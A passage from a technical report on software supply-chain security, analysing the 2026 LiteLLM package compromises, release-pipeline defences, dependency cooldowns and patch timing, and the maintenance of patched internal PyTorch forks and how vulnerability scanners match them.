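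FutureSearch's and PyPI's download counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch's figures work out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically. The number of downloads may exceed the number of victims, since one build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times.

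By default, the scripts that LiteLLM published for checking old logs search only up to 12:44 UTC, at least 27 minutes before the quarantine, according to PyPI's timeline. LiteLLM's written advice covers installations up to 16:00, so users should extend the search to that time.

The number of organisations affected is even less certain. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that, according to the security company CloudSEK, the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. These figures are estimates of possible exposure, not counts of confirmed breaches, although the article's headline states the exposure as fact. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

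### The new release pipeline

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for a week while outside security companies examined its code and build process. It rotated its keys, deleted about 6,000 old branches that an attacker might have misused, and compared earlier packages with the source code on GitHub. It then introduced a new pipeline, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*.

The new pipeline ran security scans in an isolated environment that held no publishing keys. A scanner needs to read the code, but it doesn't need permission to publish anything. An attacker who compromises the isolated scanner can't steal the keys, but can still make it give false results or copy the code it reads. Copied code is a greater concern for a company with private code than for an open-source project.

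LiteLLM also moved the release process into a separate repository and adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent credentials with short-lived tokens. A project's maintainers specify which automated workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI gives it a token. The company began signing its Docker images and locked the tags of published versions on Docker Hub so that nobody could replace an old image under the same version number.

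These changes addressed the weaknesses that the March attackers had exploited. If Trivy had run in isolation, it would have had no publishing credentials to read. Short-lived tokens would also have helped, but only with isolation, because malicious code running in the same environment as the release step might have requested a token and used it immediately.

### LiteLLM on 21 October

The October attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository, according to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit, and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled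 the master key.

The platform needed a GitHub token to submit its proposals, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave access to every repository. GitHub did not require a second proof of identity because the owner had already supplied one when creating the token.

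That evening the attacker added temporary branches to two of the company's repositories and used them to run workflows that stole more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) revealed the runs after the malicious release.

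On 21 October the attacker tried to change the release pipeline to build LiteLLM from a different repository. Approval rules blocked the proposed change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and then made the change. The new source was "Berri-AI/litellm", which differed from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. The times below come mainly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026).

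| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the repository's rules and changes the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
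| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the malicious images |

It was early morning in California, and the company had to wake the people who could change its Docker registry. The official image had been a safe alternative to PyPI in March, but it no longer was. The malicious image carried its version number and the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, which customers use to receive updates automatically. Customers of the company's private enterprise registry were not affected.

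### What the October malware took

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the malware for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The malware ran through Python's start-up files, stole credentials, and could load further code from the attacker. A Python script on the same machine could trigger it even if the script did not use LiteLLM.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a summary of SafeDep's analysis, reports that the malware looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI programming tools. The malware also read the gateway's database, where a company may keep its keys for every model provider.

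The security company Wiz estimated that version 1.107.0 had about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of its release, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, notes that criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

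*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM with pip, because pip is a Python program and running it first would restart the malware. Users then had to rotate every secret the machine could reach. The post also reports an early theory that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Jensen and Wang later replaced that theory with the account of the master key.

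### Why the new pipeline did not prevent the attack

The new pipeline protected LiteLLM's publishing credentials from theft, but in October the attacker didn't need to steal them, because the owner's and engineers' tokens were enough to make the pipeline publish a package. PyPI's Trusted Publishing check worked as designed and confirmed that the request came from the approved workflow. Keeping tests and releases in separate repositories didn't help either, because the owner's token could change both.

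LiteLLM had also weakened its release approval process that week. Normally an engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. To publish fixes more often, the company had temporarily let any second engineer approve a release instead. The attacker had tokens from two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

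Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule about the device anyway. They are probably right, but this suggests the approval should have depended on something the owner of the GitHub organisation couldn't change. For example, the device could have held the key for signing releases. An attacker might still have published a malicious image, but without a valid signature.

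The attacker began overriding the repository's rules about 90 minutes before the package appeared on PyPI, so an immediate phone alert from GitHub might also have prevented the release, although it was just after 3 a.m. in California. A later review of GitHub's run records would have been less useful because the attacker was deleting them.

The simplest remedies were available earlier. Cancelling the master key in May would have made it useless, whereas overwriting the file did not remove any copies people had already made. A token that could only propose changes to particular repositories would also have limited the damage, even after someone broke into the Agent Platform.

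### What a signature proves

LiteLLM signs its Docker images with a tool called cosign. In the system it used until November, cosign computed a signature from the image's contents and a private key held by the company. Customers could check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proved that someone with access to the private key had signed that exact image, but not that the code was safe or that an employee had authorised the release.

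In October, LiteLLM's pipeline built and signed the malicious release as it would a genuine one, so a customer who checked the image's signature would have found nothing wrong. The check is more useful against someone who has stolen only the password to a Docker registry, because they could upload an altered image but couldn't give it a valid signature without access to the signing key.

The company replaced its signing key on 23 October, and LiteLLM adopted keyless signing in November. The pipeline now proves its identity to a signing service and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key for an attacker to steal. To check a release, a customer confirms that the certificate names the expected workflow.

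Checking the certificate would probably not have exposed the October release either. The instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tell customers to look for the release workflow in the company's "project-releaser" repository. Jensen and Wang describe an attack on that repository, so a malicious release from the same workflow could have received the expected certificate.

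### Attestations and SLSA

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a package file was built, and may identify the workflow, the source code and the time of the build. PyPI supports attestations for projects that use Trusted Publishing. It recommends them partly because users can take a missing attestation as a sign that a release did not come through the usual workflow.

A missing attestation would have been a useful warning in the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded packages directly, but LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only afterwards. A missing attestation means little unless the project's earlier releases had attestations and the user's tools check for them.

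SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for producing and checking this kind of evidence. At its first build level, a project supplies a record, called provenance, of how it built the software. The second level requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third requires stronger isolation between builds and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance to its pipeline.

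Even the third level would not have blocked the October release by itself. The attacker had changed the approved workflow's instructions, so GitHub's build service could have accurately recorded that the approved workflow built the package. The attacker did not have to break into the service or forge its records.

Provenance that recorded where the workflow fetched LiteLLM's code could have exposed the attack. It would have named "Berri-AI/litellm", and a program that required an exact match with "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the release, though a person might have missed the extra hyphen. Provenance that identified only the repository containing the release workflow would have looked normal.

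### The defences against both attacks

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| User pins LiteLLM with a hash | Blocks both malicious versions | Blocks the malicious version |
| LiteLLM pins Trivy with a hash | Probably prevents the theft of credentials | No effect |
| Isolated scanning job | Keeps credentials away from Trivy | No effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Help if Trivy can't request them | No effect, because the real pipeline requests them |
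| Docker image signature | Irrelevant to packages on PyPI | Valid on the malicious image |
| Build attestation | Missing from a direct upload | Valid unless the user checks the code's source |
| Comparison with the genuine source code | Reveals the added files | Probably reveals the added files |

Pinning was the most dependable defence for users, provided they had chosen the version before the attack. As with torchtriton, it could not protect someone who updated the lock file during the attack. Docker users had to pin the image's digest, a hash of the whole image, because a tag such as `latest` can point to a new image at any time.

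Comparing the package with its source code can protect people who want to update. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* emphasises that the packages published in March did not match LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The October package came from the lookalike repository, so a comparison with the genuine one would probably have exposed it too. The check takes some work because legitimate packages often contain files that the build process creates. An attacker with the owner's token could also have put the malware in the genuine repository. The comparison would then have found no difference, but LiteLLM's engineers would have been more likely to notice the malware.

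## Updating at once or waiting

A lock file protects a service only until someone updates the file, and the team then has to decide how new a version to accept. Installing a release on the day it appears fixes any known flaws it addresses, but the release may contain malicious code that nobody has noticed yet, or it may accidentally crash the service. A team that waits a week avoids most bad releases but spends that week running the old version with its publicly known flaws.

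### How long malicious releases stay available

PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM in under three hours in both March and October. Malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, also lasted only hours in March, according to *Dependency cooldowns*. *Avoid risky Python updates* (2026) describes a similar attack that spring on PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models.

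*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that the engineer William Woodruff examined ten well-known supply chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had a window of less than a week. The sample is small, and it can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. The fake torchtriton was on PyPI for about five days, but a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used across Linux, was public for about five weeks in 2024.

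Waiting also fails when an attacker alters an old version. A rule based on age would have accepted the code that attackers placed under Trivy's existing version tags.

### How soon attackers exploit disclosed flaws

The security company VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. According to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), exploitation of about 29% of them began on or before the day the CVE was published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the share was 23% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, but that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

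Two other companies report much shorter times. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them, within a week for 63%, and within 30 days for 85%. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of it started in the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The samples probably explain much of the difference, since VulnCheck's includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years after disclosure.

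All these percentages leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, about 200 CVEs reached its list of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication. Its other figures imply that this was roughly 0.6% of the CVEs published in that period. Most but not all fixes can therefore wait a week without harm.

Many companies already take far longer than a week to patch flaws. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws with known exploitation take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). A company that slow would lose little by adding a cooldown, because its other delays are longer.

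### Expected loss as a function of delay

The expected loss from waiting *d* days to install a release can be written as:

L(d) = M × m(d) + B × b(d) + V × v(d)

M is the chance that the release is malicious, multiplied by the harm that installing it would cause, and m(d) is the share of malicious releases still undetected after *d* days. B and b(d) are the same quantities for releases that accidentally break something. V is the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the old version against this service, multiplied by the harm that would cause, and v(d) is the share of those attacks that begin within *d* days. Waiting reduces the first two terms and increases the third.

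Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious and installing it would cost an AI company $2 million, so M is $200. One release in 200 causes an outage that costs $10,000, so B is $50. An exploited flaw would also cost $2 million. The chance of exploitation is one in 10,000 for an ordinary update, which may contain an unannounced fix, and one in 1,000 for a fix with a published advisory, so V is $200 for the ordinary update and $2,000 for the security fix.

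| Delay | m(d) | b(d) | v(d) | Loss, ordinary update | Loss, security fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | $250 | $250 |
| 7 days | 20% | 40% | 63% | $186 | $1,320 |
| 30 days | 10% | 20% | 85% | $200 | $1,730 |

The seven-day figure for malicious releases comes from Woodruff's ten attacks, and the exploitation figures come from CrowdSec. The rest are assumptions. With these numbers, the company should wait a week for ordinary updates and install security fixes immediately. Waiting a week is better than updating at once if the chance of a costly exploit is below about one in 6,600.

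The example exaggerates the benefit of speed. It assumes that an immediate update prevents every attack, although some attacks begin before a fix exists. It also treats the first attack anywhere as an attack on this company, which might not be a target until weeks later. But V could be much higher than in the table for a gateway that faces the internet and holds valuable keys.

### Setting a cooldown in pip and uv

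Both installers can ignore versions that are too new. In pip, the setting goes in the configuration file `pip.conf`:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

"P7D" is a standard way to write a period of seven days. With this setting, pip chooses only from versions that have been on PyPI for at least a week, as InfoQ (2026) explains. The equivalent for uv goes in a project's `pyproject.toml`:

```
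[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
```

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Protect Against Python Supply Chain Attacks with uv*, it is better to set the cooldown as a duration than as a fixed date, because the window then moves forward each day. Willison's list of release dates shows that uv has accepted durations since December 2025 and pip since version 26.1 in April 2026. The cooldown also covers transitive dependencies, because it limits every version the resolver can choose. It works only if the package index reports when each file was uploaded, which some private indexes don't do.

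A programmer can install an urgent fix by setting pip's cooldown to zero days and naming the exact version. This also lifts the cooldown for every other package that the same command installs, so the programmer needs to lock those. uv can exempt a single package and keep the cooldown for the rest.

Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, gained a cooldown setting in July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026, usually with a delay of seven days. Another project misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect. Dependabot's cooldown doesn't apply when a programmer runs pip by hand, so a team should also set one in the installer.

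### Deadlines for installing fixes

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, describes five levels of security for companies that need to protect model weights, the fifth meant to withstand the most capable states. At the second level, production systems must receive security updates within 21 days and personal devices within seven. At the third, critical updates are due within seven days on production systems and two days on personal devices. RAND would deny access to any system that misses its deadline.

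A seven-day cooldown leaves two weeks of the 21-day limit for testing and installation. It uses up the whole seven-day limit, because the installer won't accept the fix until the deadline. On a personal device, it would exceed the two-day limit by five days. The three-day cooldown in PyPI's own examples would leave four days of the seven-day limit for production systems at the third level.

Some US government deadlines are now shorter than RAND's. A June 2026 CISA directive gives federal agencies three days to deal with the riskiest flaws, such as those that attackers are already exploiting and can exploit automatically. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or another mitigation already exists. Agencies must also check whether anyone has used the flaw against them. Private companies don't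 have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to adopt similar rules.

### A faster route for security fixes

Teams usually meet such deadlines by letting security fixes skip the cooldown. The update bots Dependabot and Renovate do this by default. Dependabot proposes an ordinary update once a new version is out, but a security update only after someone publishes an advisory, according to *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026). A developer still has to accept either kind of update, and many of the Java projects in that study installed fixes very late even when they used Dependabot.

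A company needs both routes because advisories can be slow. A team taking ordinary updates after a seven-day cooldown would have had the fix for PyTorch's `torch.load` flaw about ten weeks earlier than through the faster route.

An attacker would want a malicious release to take the faster route. If a team exempts any version whose release notes mention a security fix from the waiting period, the attacker only has to write such a note. Requiring an advisory is safer, but an attacker who controls a package could report a real flaw in it and include malware with the fix. The thief who held the LiteLLM owner's GitHub token in October could probably have drafted an advisory in the project's name. An attacker could also wait for a genuine advisory and publish a malicious version numbered just above the fixed one, which a tool that always takes the newest version would install.

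None of the attacks described so far worked this way, but the precautions take little effort. The faster route should accept only the exact version named in an advisory that someone outside the project has reviewed, and leave every other package locked. A security fix is often a few lines long, so an engineer can compare the new code with the previous version. The engineer can also run it first on a machine that holds no keys.

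The team also has to decide which advisories qualify, and CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is too narrow to be the only test. VulnCheck recorded exploitation of 28 flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two of them to break into servers running LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, where they stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote.

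### What happens if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on other people installing new releases first and getting hacked, which it calls "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". If every user waited seven days, it argues, nobody would notice the malware until everyone installed it on the eighth day.

Supporters of cooldowns reply that scanners can find malware by examining a package's contents, without anyone installing the package in production. A cooldown gives security companies a week to run these scanners before their customers install a new release.

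The discovery of the malicious March LiteLLM release supports the objection. McMahon found the malware because it froze a laptop, and 13 PyPI users reported the package as malicious. If all of them had used a seven-day cooldown, those reports would not have arrived that morning. A scanner might have caught the new start-up file in version 1.82.8, but there is no public evidence that one alerted PyPI before the users did. An engineer also discovered the XZ backdoor through use, while investigating slow logins on a test system.

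Other cases support the reply. Reports from trusted researchers stopped the malicious telnyx release within hours, and an employee of a security company reported the October LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it reached PyPI. Both responses were fast enough to protect anyone who waits a week before updating.

Universal waiting is also a long way off, since only about 9% of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted Dependabot's cooldown. Cooldowns are therefore useful now, but if most people adopted them, their value would depend more on scanners. Attackers could adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first eight days. A scanner that only watches what a package does on its first day would miss this malware, though one that reads the code might still find it. A large AI company can partly answer the free-rider complaint by scanning new releases during its own cooldown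 and reporting what it finds.

### AI-found flaws and the volume of fixes

AI tools have greatly increased the number of patches that organizations must install if they update at once. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws, and the shorter time to fix them, when it issued its June directive.

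Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs rose by 45%, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Evidence of exploitation often appears months later, so the exploitation figures will probably rise.

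A published fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Google reported in November that criminals were using language models for this work, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). As this gets easier, v(d) in the formula will rise faster in the first few days, which strengthens the case for installing fixes for exposed services at once but doesn't justify rushing all 1,200.

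### The November 2026 outages

The Associated Press story describes a week in which Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency all had technical failures. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues updated the story on 25 November to add a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, but still reported no link between the outages.

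The clearest evidence that hurried patching caused a failure concerns the NSA. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and an alert in October urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that its network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance.

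The other cases are weaker evidence. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, but neither said it had been rushing out a security fix. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. A seven-day cooldown would not have revealed the defect, which took months to cause trouble. Security experts told Reuters that rapid patching was probably a major factor in the outages, though the causes remained unclear. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

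An AI operator can reduce this risk without waiting a week by installing an urgent fix on one or two serving machines, sending them a small share of requests, and updating the rest once those machines have restarted and run normally. Keeping the previous build ready lets the operator revert quickly if the fix fails, although reverting also restores the original flaw.

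## Internal forks and how they are maintained

Sometimes an operator needs a security fix but can't install the release that contains it. Suppose a serving machine runs PyTorch 2.5.1 with a compiled extension that doesn't yet work with 2.6.0, the first version with the `torch.load` fix. The operator can copy the fix into its own copy of 2.5.1, but it then has to maintain that copy as an internal fork.

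### Five ways to keep a copy

People use the word "fork" loosely for several arrangements, which differ mainly in who has to supply the next security fix.

| Arrangement | What the organisation changes | Who writes security fixes | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mirror | Nothing | Upstream | Admit the fixed version to the mirror |
| Copy in its own repository | Nothing at first | Upstream | Notice the fix and copy it in |
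| Fork with carried patches | A few files | Mostly upstream | Move to the fixed version or backport the fix |
| Diverged fork | Much of the code | The organisation | Check every upstream flaw and write its own fix |
| Plug-in | Nothing in the upstream code | Upstream for the main program, the plug-in's developers for the rest | Keep the two compatible |

A private mirror is a company's own package server, which holds unmodified files from a public registry. Names, versions and hashes stay the same, so scanners work as usual. But a mirror can preserve a malicious release. A mirror that copied LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the morning of 24 March would have kept serving it after PyPI deleted it, until someone removed it by hand.

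Programmers often copy a library's source files into their own repository, a practice called vendoring. The copy may start out identical to the original, but no installer will update it. Programmers also tend to make small edits to the copy without recording them, which turns it into an unplanned fork.

In a fork with carried patches, engineers keep a short list of their own changes on top of an upstream version. They can reapply these changes to each new version, so they still get most upstream fixes. A fork has permanently diverged when its code differs so much that upstream fixes no longer apply. Valkey, a public example, split from the Redis database in 2024 after Redis changed its licence, and Valkey now has its own maintainers and releases.

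An organisation can avoid copying the upstream code by putting its changes in a plug-in, a separate package that attaches at places the upstream project defines. This works only if upstream offers a suitable attachment point. It would not help with the `torch.load` flaw, which is in PyTorch's own code.

### Backporting a fix to PyTorch 2.5.1

The engineer first records the exact upstream commit the fork came from. NVIDIA once did this well for the PyTorch 1.2.0 build in its containers. Its notes gave the last upstream commit included, 9130ab38 from 31 July 2019, and mentioned a cherry-picked change, one that engineers had copied in separately. With that information, anyone can list the upstream changes that the build lacks.

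Each of the company's own changes should be a separate commit, with a note of its purpose and a link to the upstream change it came from. When the company moves to a newer version of PyTorch, Git can reapply these commits in order. Engineers can then drop any that upstream has since adopted, which keeps the set of internal changes small.

Someone also has to watch the upstream project for fixes, because advisories can come months later. The patch gap is the time between a public fix and its installation in a particular copy. For the `torch.load` flaw, the gap began in January 2025, but a team that read only advisories would not have known until April. Nobody can read every change to a project as large as PyTorch, so a small team might follow only the code that opens files or accepts network connections, which outsiders can reach most easily.

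Git can often apply an upstream fix to an older version automatically, but success shows only that the surrounding lines match. The fix may call a function that the older version doesn't have, or the older version may have another code path to the same flaw, so an engineer has to read the code and test it. Chainguard, a company that sells patched versions of older Python packages, runs the upstream project's tests before and after applying each fix, and writes further tests for the flaw itself. A new test should also fail on the unpatched version. The test for redis-py 4.5.3 passed without checking for the bug, and running it on the old code would have exposed the mistake.

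### Testing numerical results and speed

A rebuilt PyTorch can pass its tests and still change a model's output. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different compiler or version of cuBLAS may add numbers in a different order, and a language model performs billions of additions for every word.

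The engineer can run a fixed set of prompts through the old and new builds and compare the scores that the model assigns to each possible next word. The `torch.load` fix affects only how PyTorch opens files, so the scores should be identical when both builds run on the same machine with repeatable settings. Any difference, even a small one that would be normal after a change to the numerical code, suggests that the rebuild changed something else.

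Speed needs a separate test, because a company's build may lack optimisations that the official wheel has. If a new build is 3% slower, a service on 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to handle the same traffic. The test should use realistic traffic, since a slowdown may appear only when the engine handles many requests at once.

The build pipeline then has to produce a wheel for every combination of Python and CUDA versions in use. Compiled extensions such as FlashAttention may need rebuilding too. The company publishes the finished wheels on its private index and puts their hashes in its lock files.

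### Version numbers for a fork

Python has a standard way to label a patched copy of a package. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*, the current text of a standard first approved as PEP 440, lets a downstream project add a plus sign and a local label to the upstream version. A company's third build of PyTorch 2.5.1 could be 2.5.1+corp.3. The label means that the build should work wherever 2.5.1 does but may contain different code. In *Local version identifiers for custom builds and transitive dependencies*, a programmer planning a private index says such labels would help distinguish private builds from official ones during a security incident.

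Linux distributions had the same need. Stufft (2014), in *Local version identifiers from PEP 440 in practice*, explained that the main purpose of these identifiers was to let a distribution such as Debian mark the packages it had patched. For this reason, a requirement for exactly PyTorch 2.5.1 also accepts 2.5.1+corp.3, so packages with that requirement don't need editing. Installers rank the labelled version above the plain one, so they prefer the patched build when both are available.

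That preference can fail without warning. If the private index is offline and the installer also searches PyPI, it will install the official, unpatched version to meet a requirement for 2.5.1. The lock file should therefore specify the full version, 2.5.1+corp.3, and include its hash.

The full stop before the 3 also matters, because installers compare a part of the label as a number only if it consists entirely of digits, and otherwise compare it as text. Version 2.5.1+corp.10 therefore comes after 2.5.1+corp.9, but 2.5.1+corp10 comes before 2.5.1+corp9, so an installer would treat the older build as the newer one.

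### How advisories match a patched PyTorch

In OSV's *Open Source Vulnerability format*, a range of affected versions can end with either a "fixed" version, the first that contains the repair, or a "last affected" version, the newest known to be vulnerable.

If the range ends with "fixed in 2.6.0", version 2.5.1+corp.3 falls inside it, so the scanner reports the build even though the company has patched it. If the range ends with "last affected 2.5.1", the build falls outside it, because 2.5.1+corp.3 comes after 2.5.1, just as a build with a CUDA label does. The scanner then reports nothing, even if the company made the build only to improve speed and never applied the security fix.

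A scanner may instead treat the range as a Python version requirement, such as `<2.6.0` or `<=2.5.1`. These requirements follow different rules, which ignore local labels and exclude pre-release versions of 2.6.0 from `<2.6.0`. The table applies both methods to four builds. The third is a PyTorch build from NVIDIA, and the fourth is a renamed fork.

| Build | Ordered, fixed in 2.6.0 | Ordered, last affected 2.5.1 | Requirement `<2.6.0` | Requirement `<=2.5.1` |
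|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch 2.5.1 | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| torch 2.5.1+corp.3 | Match | No match | Match | Match |
| torch 2.6.0a0+ecf3bae40a | Match | No match | No match | No match |
| corp-torch 2.5.1 | No match | No match | No match | No match |

None of these methods checks whether the build contains the fix. A false alarm on a patched fork wastes an engineer's time, but missing an unpatched one is worse. OSV therefore asks advisory writers to give a "fixed" version where they can. Another vulnerability database, GCVE (2025), does this in its record for the `torch.load` flaw by listing versions below 2.6.0 as affected. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* describes the affected versions as "2.5.1 and prior", so a matching rule based on that description could miss a labelled fork.

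The upper limit of an affected version range can also be lost when one database copies another. nscuro (2022), in *Support limit and last_affected range events*, found a GitHub advisory that covered the Java library guava up to version 29.0. OSV's copy had no upper limit in its main range, so a scanner that used it would have reported every later version of guava as vulnerable.

### Renamed forks

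Renaming a fork suppresses real vulnerability alerts as well as false ones. Trivy takes a Python package's name from the metadata installed with it, so for a fork renamed "corp-torch", it would look for advisories under that name and find none. Renaming can work if the fork's maintainers also publish advisories under the new name. Root, a company that patches container images, adds "root-" to the names of its Python packages and has its own section in OSV's format. A company with one private fork is unlikely to do this much work.

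Renaming also causes installation problems. Other packages still require "torch", so pip would install the official PyTorch alongside "corp-torch". Both would write files to the same `torch` folder, so the result would depend on which one pip installed last. An attacker could also register "corp-torch" on PyPI and try dependency confusion, as in the torchtriton incident. A local label avoids these problems, and PyPI does not accept uploads with local labels.

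Some programs check versions themselves. The transformers library would block `torch.load` on 2.5.1+corp.3, despite the backported fix, because the library requires version 2.6 or later. According to the error message in a log on Hugging Face, the restriction doesn't cover safetensors files, so the company could convert its models to that format. It could also patch the check in transformers, but would then have to maintain two forks.

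### What real scanners report

Chainguard scanned its patched copy of werkzeug, a Python library for web services, and published the results. The scanner was Grype, which uses Syft's inventories.

| Severity of flaw | First fixed upstream | Grype's result for 3.0.2 | Grype's result for 3.0.2+cgr.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.0.3 | Reported | Not reported |
| Medium | 3.0.6 | Reported | Reported |
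| Medium | 3.0.6 | Reported | Reported |

Grype's results were correct in all six cases. Chainguard backports fixes only for high and critical flaws, so the two medium ones were still present in its copy. The "+cgr.1" label alone did not remove the first alert, because 3.0.2+cgr.1 still sorts before 3.0.3. Grype has recognised Chainguard's patched packages since version 0.100.0, but it has no such information about a company's private "+corp.3" builds, so it would probably report them as vulnerable.

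The result also depended on what Grype scanned. When Chainguard ran it on the project's source folder, Grype read version 3.0.2 from the requirements file and reported the high-severity flaw, although pip had installed the patched copy. Scanning the installed environment gave the correct result. Trivy produces the same error when the requirements file omits the label.

Trivy needs a VEX file to recognise a patched copy. With Chainguard's file, it moved the werkzeug flaw to a separate list of suppressed alerts, which showed the status "fixed" and the source of that claim. This is a good model for an internal fork because an engineer can still see the alert and check who dismissed it.

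Other scanners may skip a labelled build. cornelius-braun, in *Failure to find dependency that was installed from extra index url*, reported that pip-audit, a scanner for Python packages, could not check a copy of PyTorch from PyTorch's own index. PyPI had no release with that exact version, so pip-audit could not look up its vulnerabilities. It skipped the package and displayed a message saying so. One maintainer was inclined to add an option to ignore local labels, but not to enable it by default. Another replied that PyPI can't supply vulnerability data for releases it doesn't have, however similar the version numbers look.

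Linux distributions have the same problem because they often backport fixes without changing the upstream version number. In a Grype bug report, sekveaja (2024) showed that Syft listed one copy of the Jinja2 library twice, as a SUSE Linux package and as a Python package. Grype compared the Python entry with upstream's fixed version and raised a false alarm. A maintainer explained that Syft couldn't tell which entry had better vulnerability data, and that dropping either might hide a real flaw.

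### Recording the fork in an SBOM and VEX

An SBOM can store a component's pedigree, a record of the software it came from and the changes its owner made. In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the patched PyTorch might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
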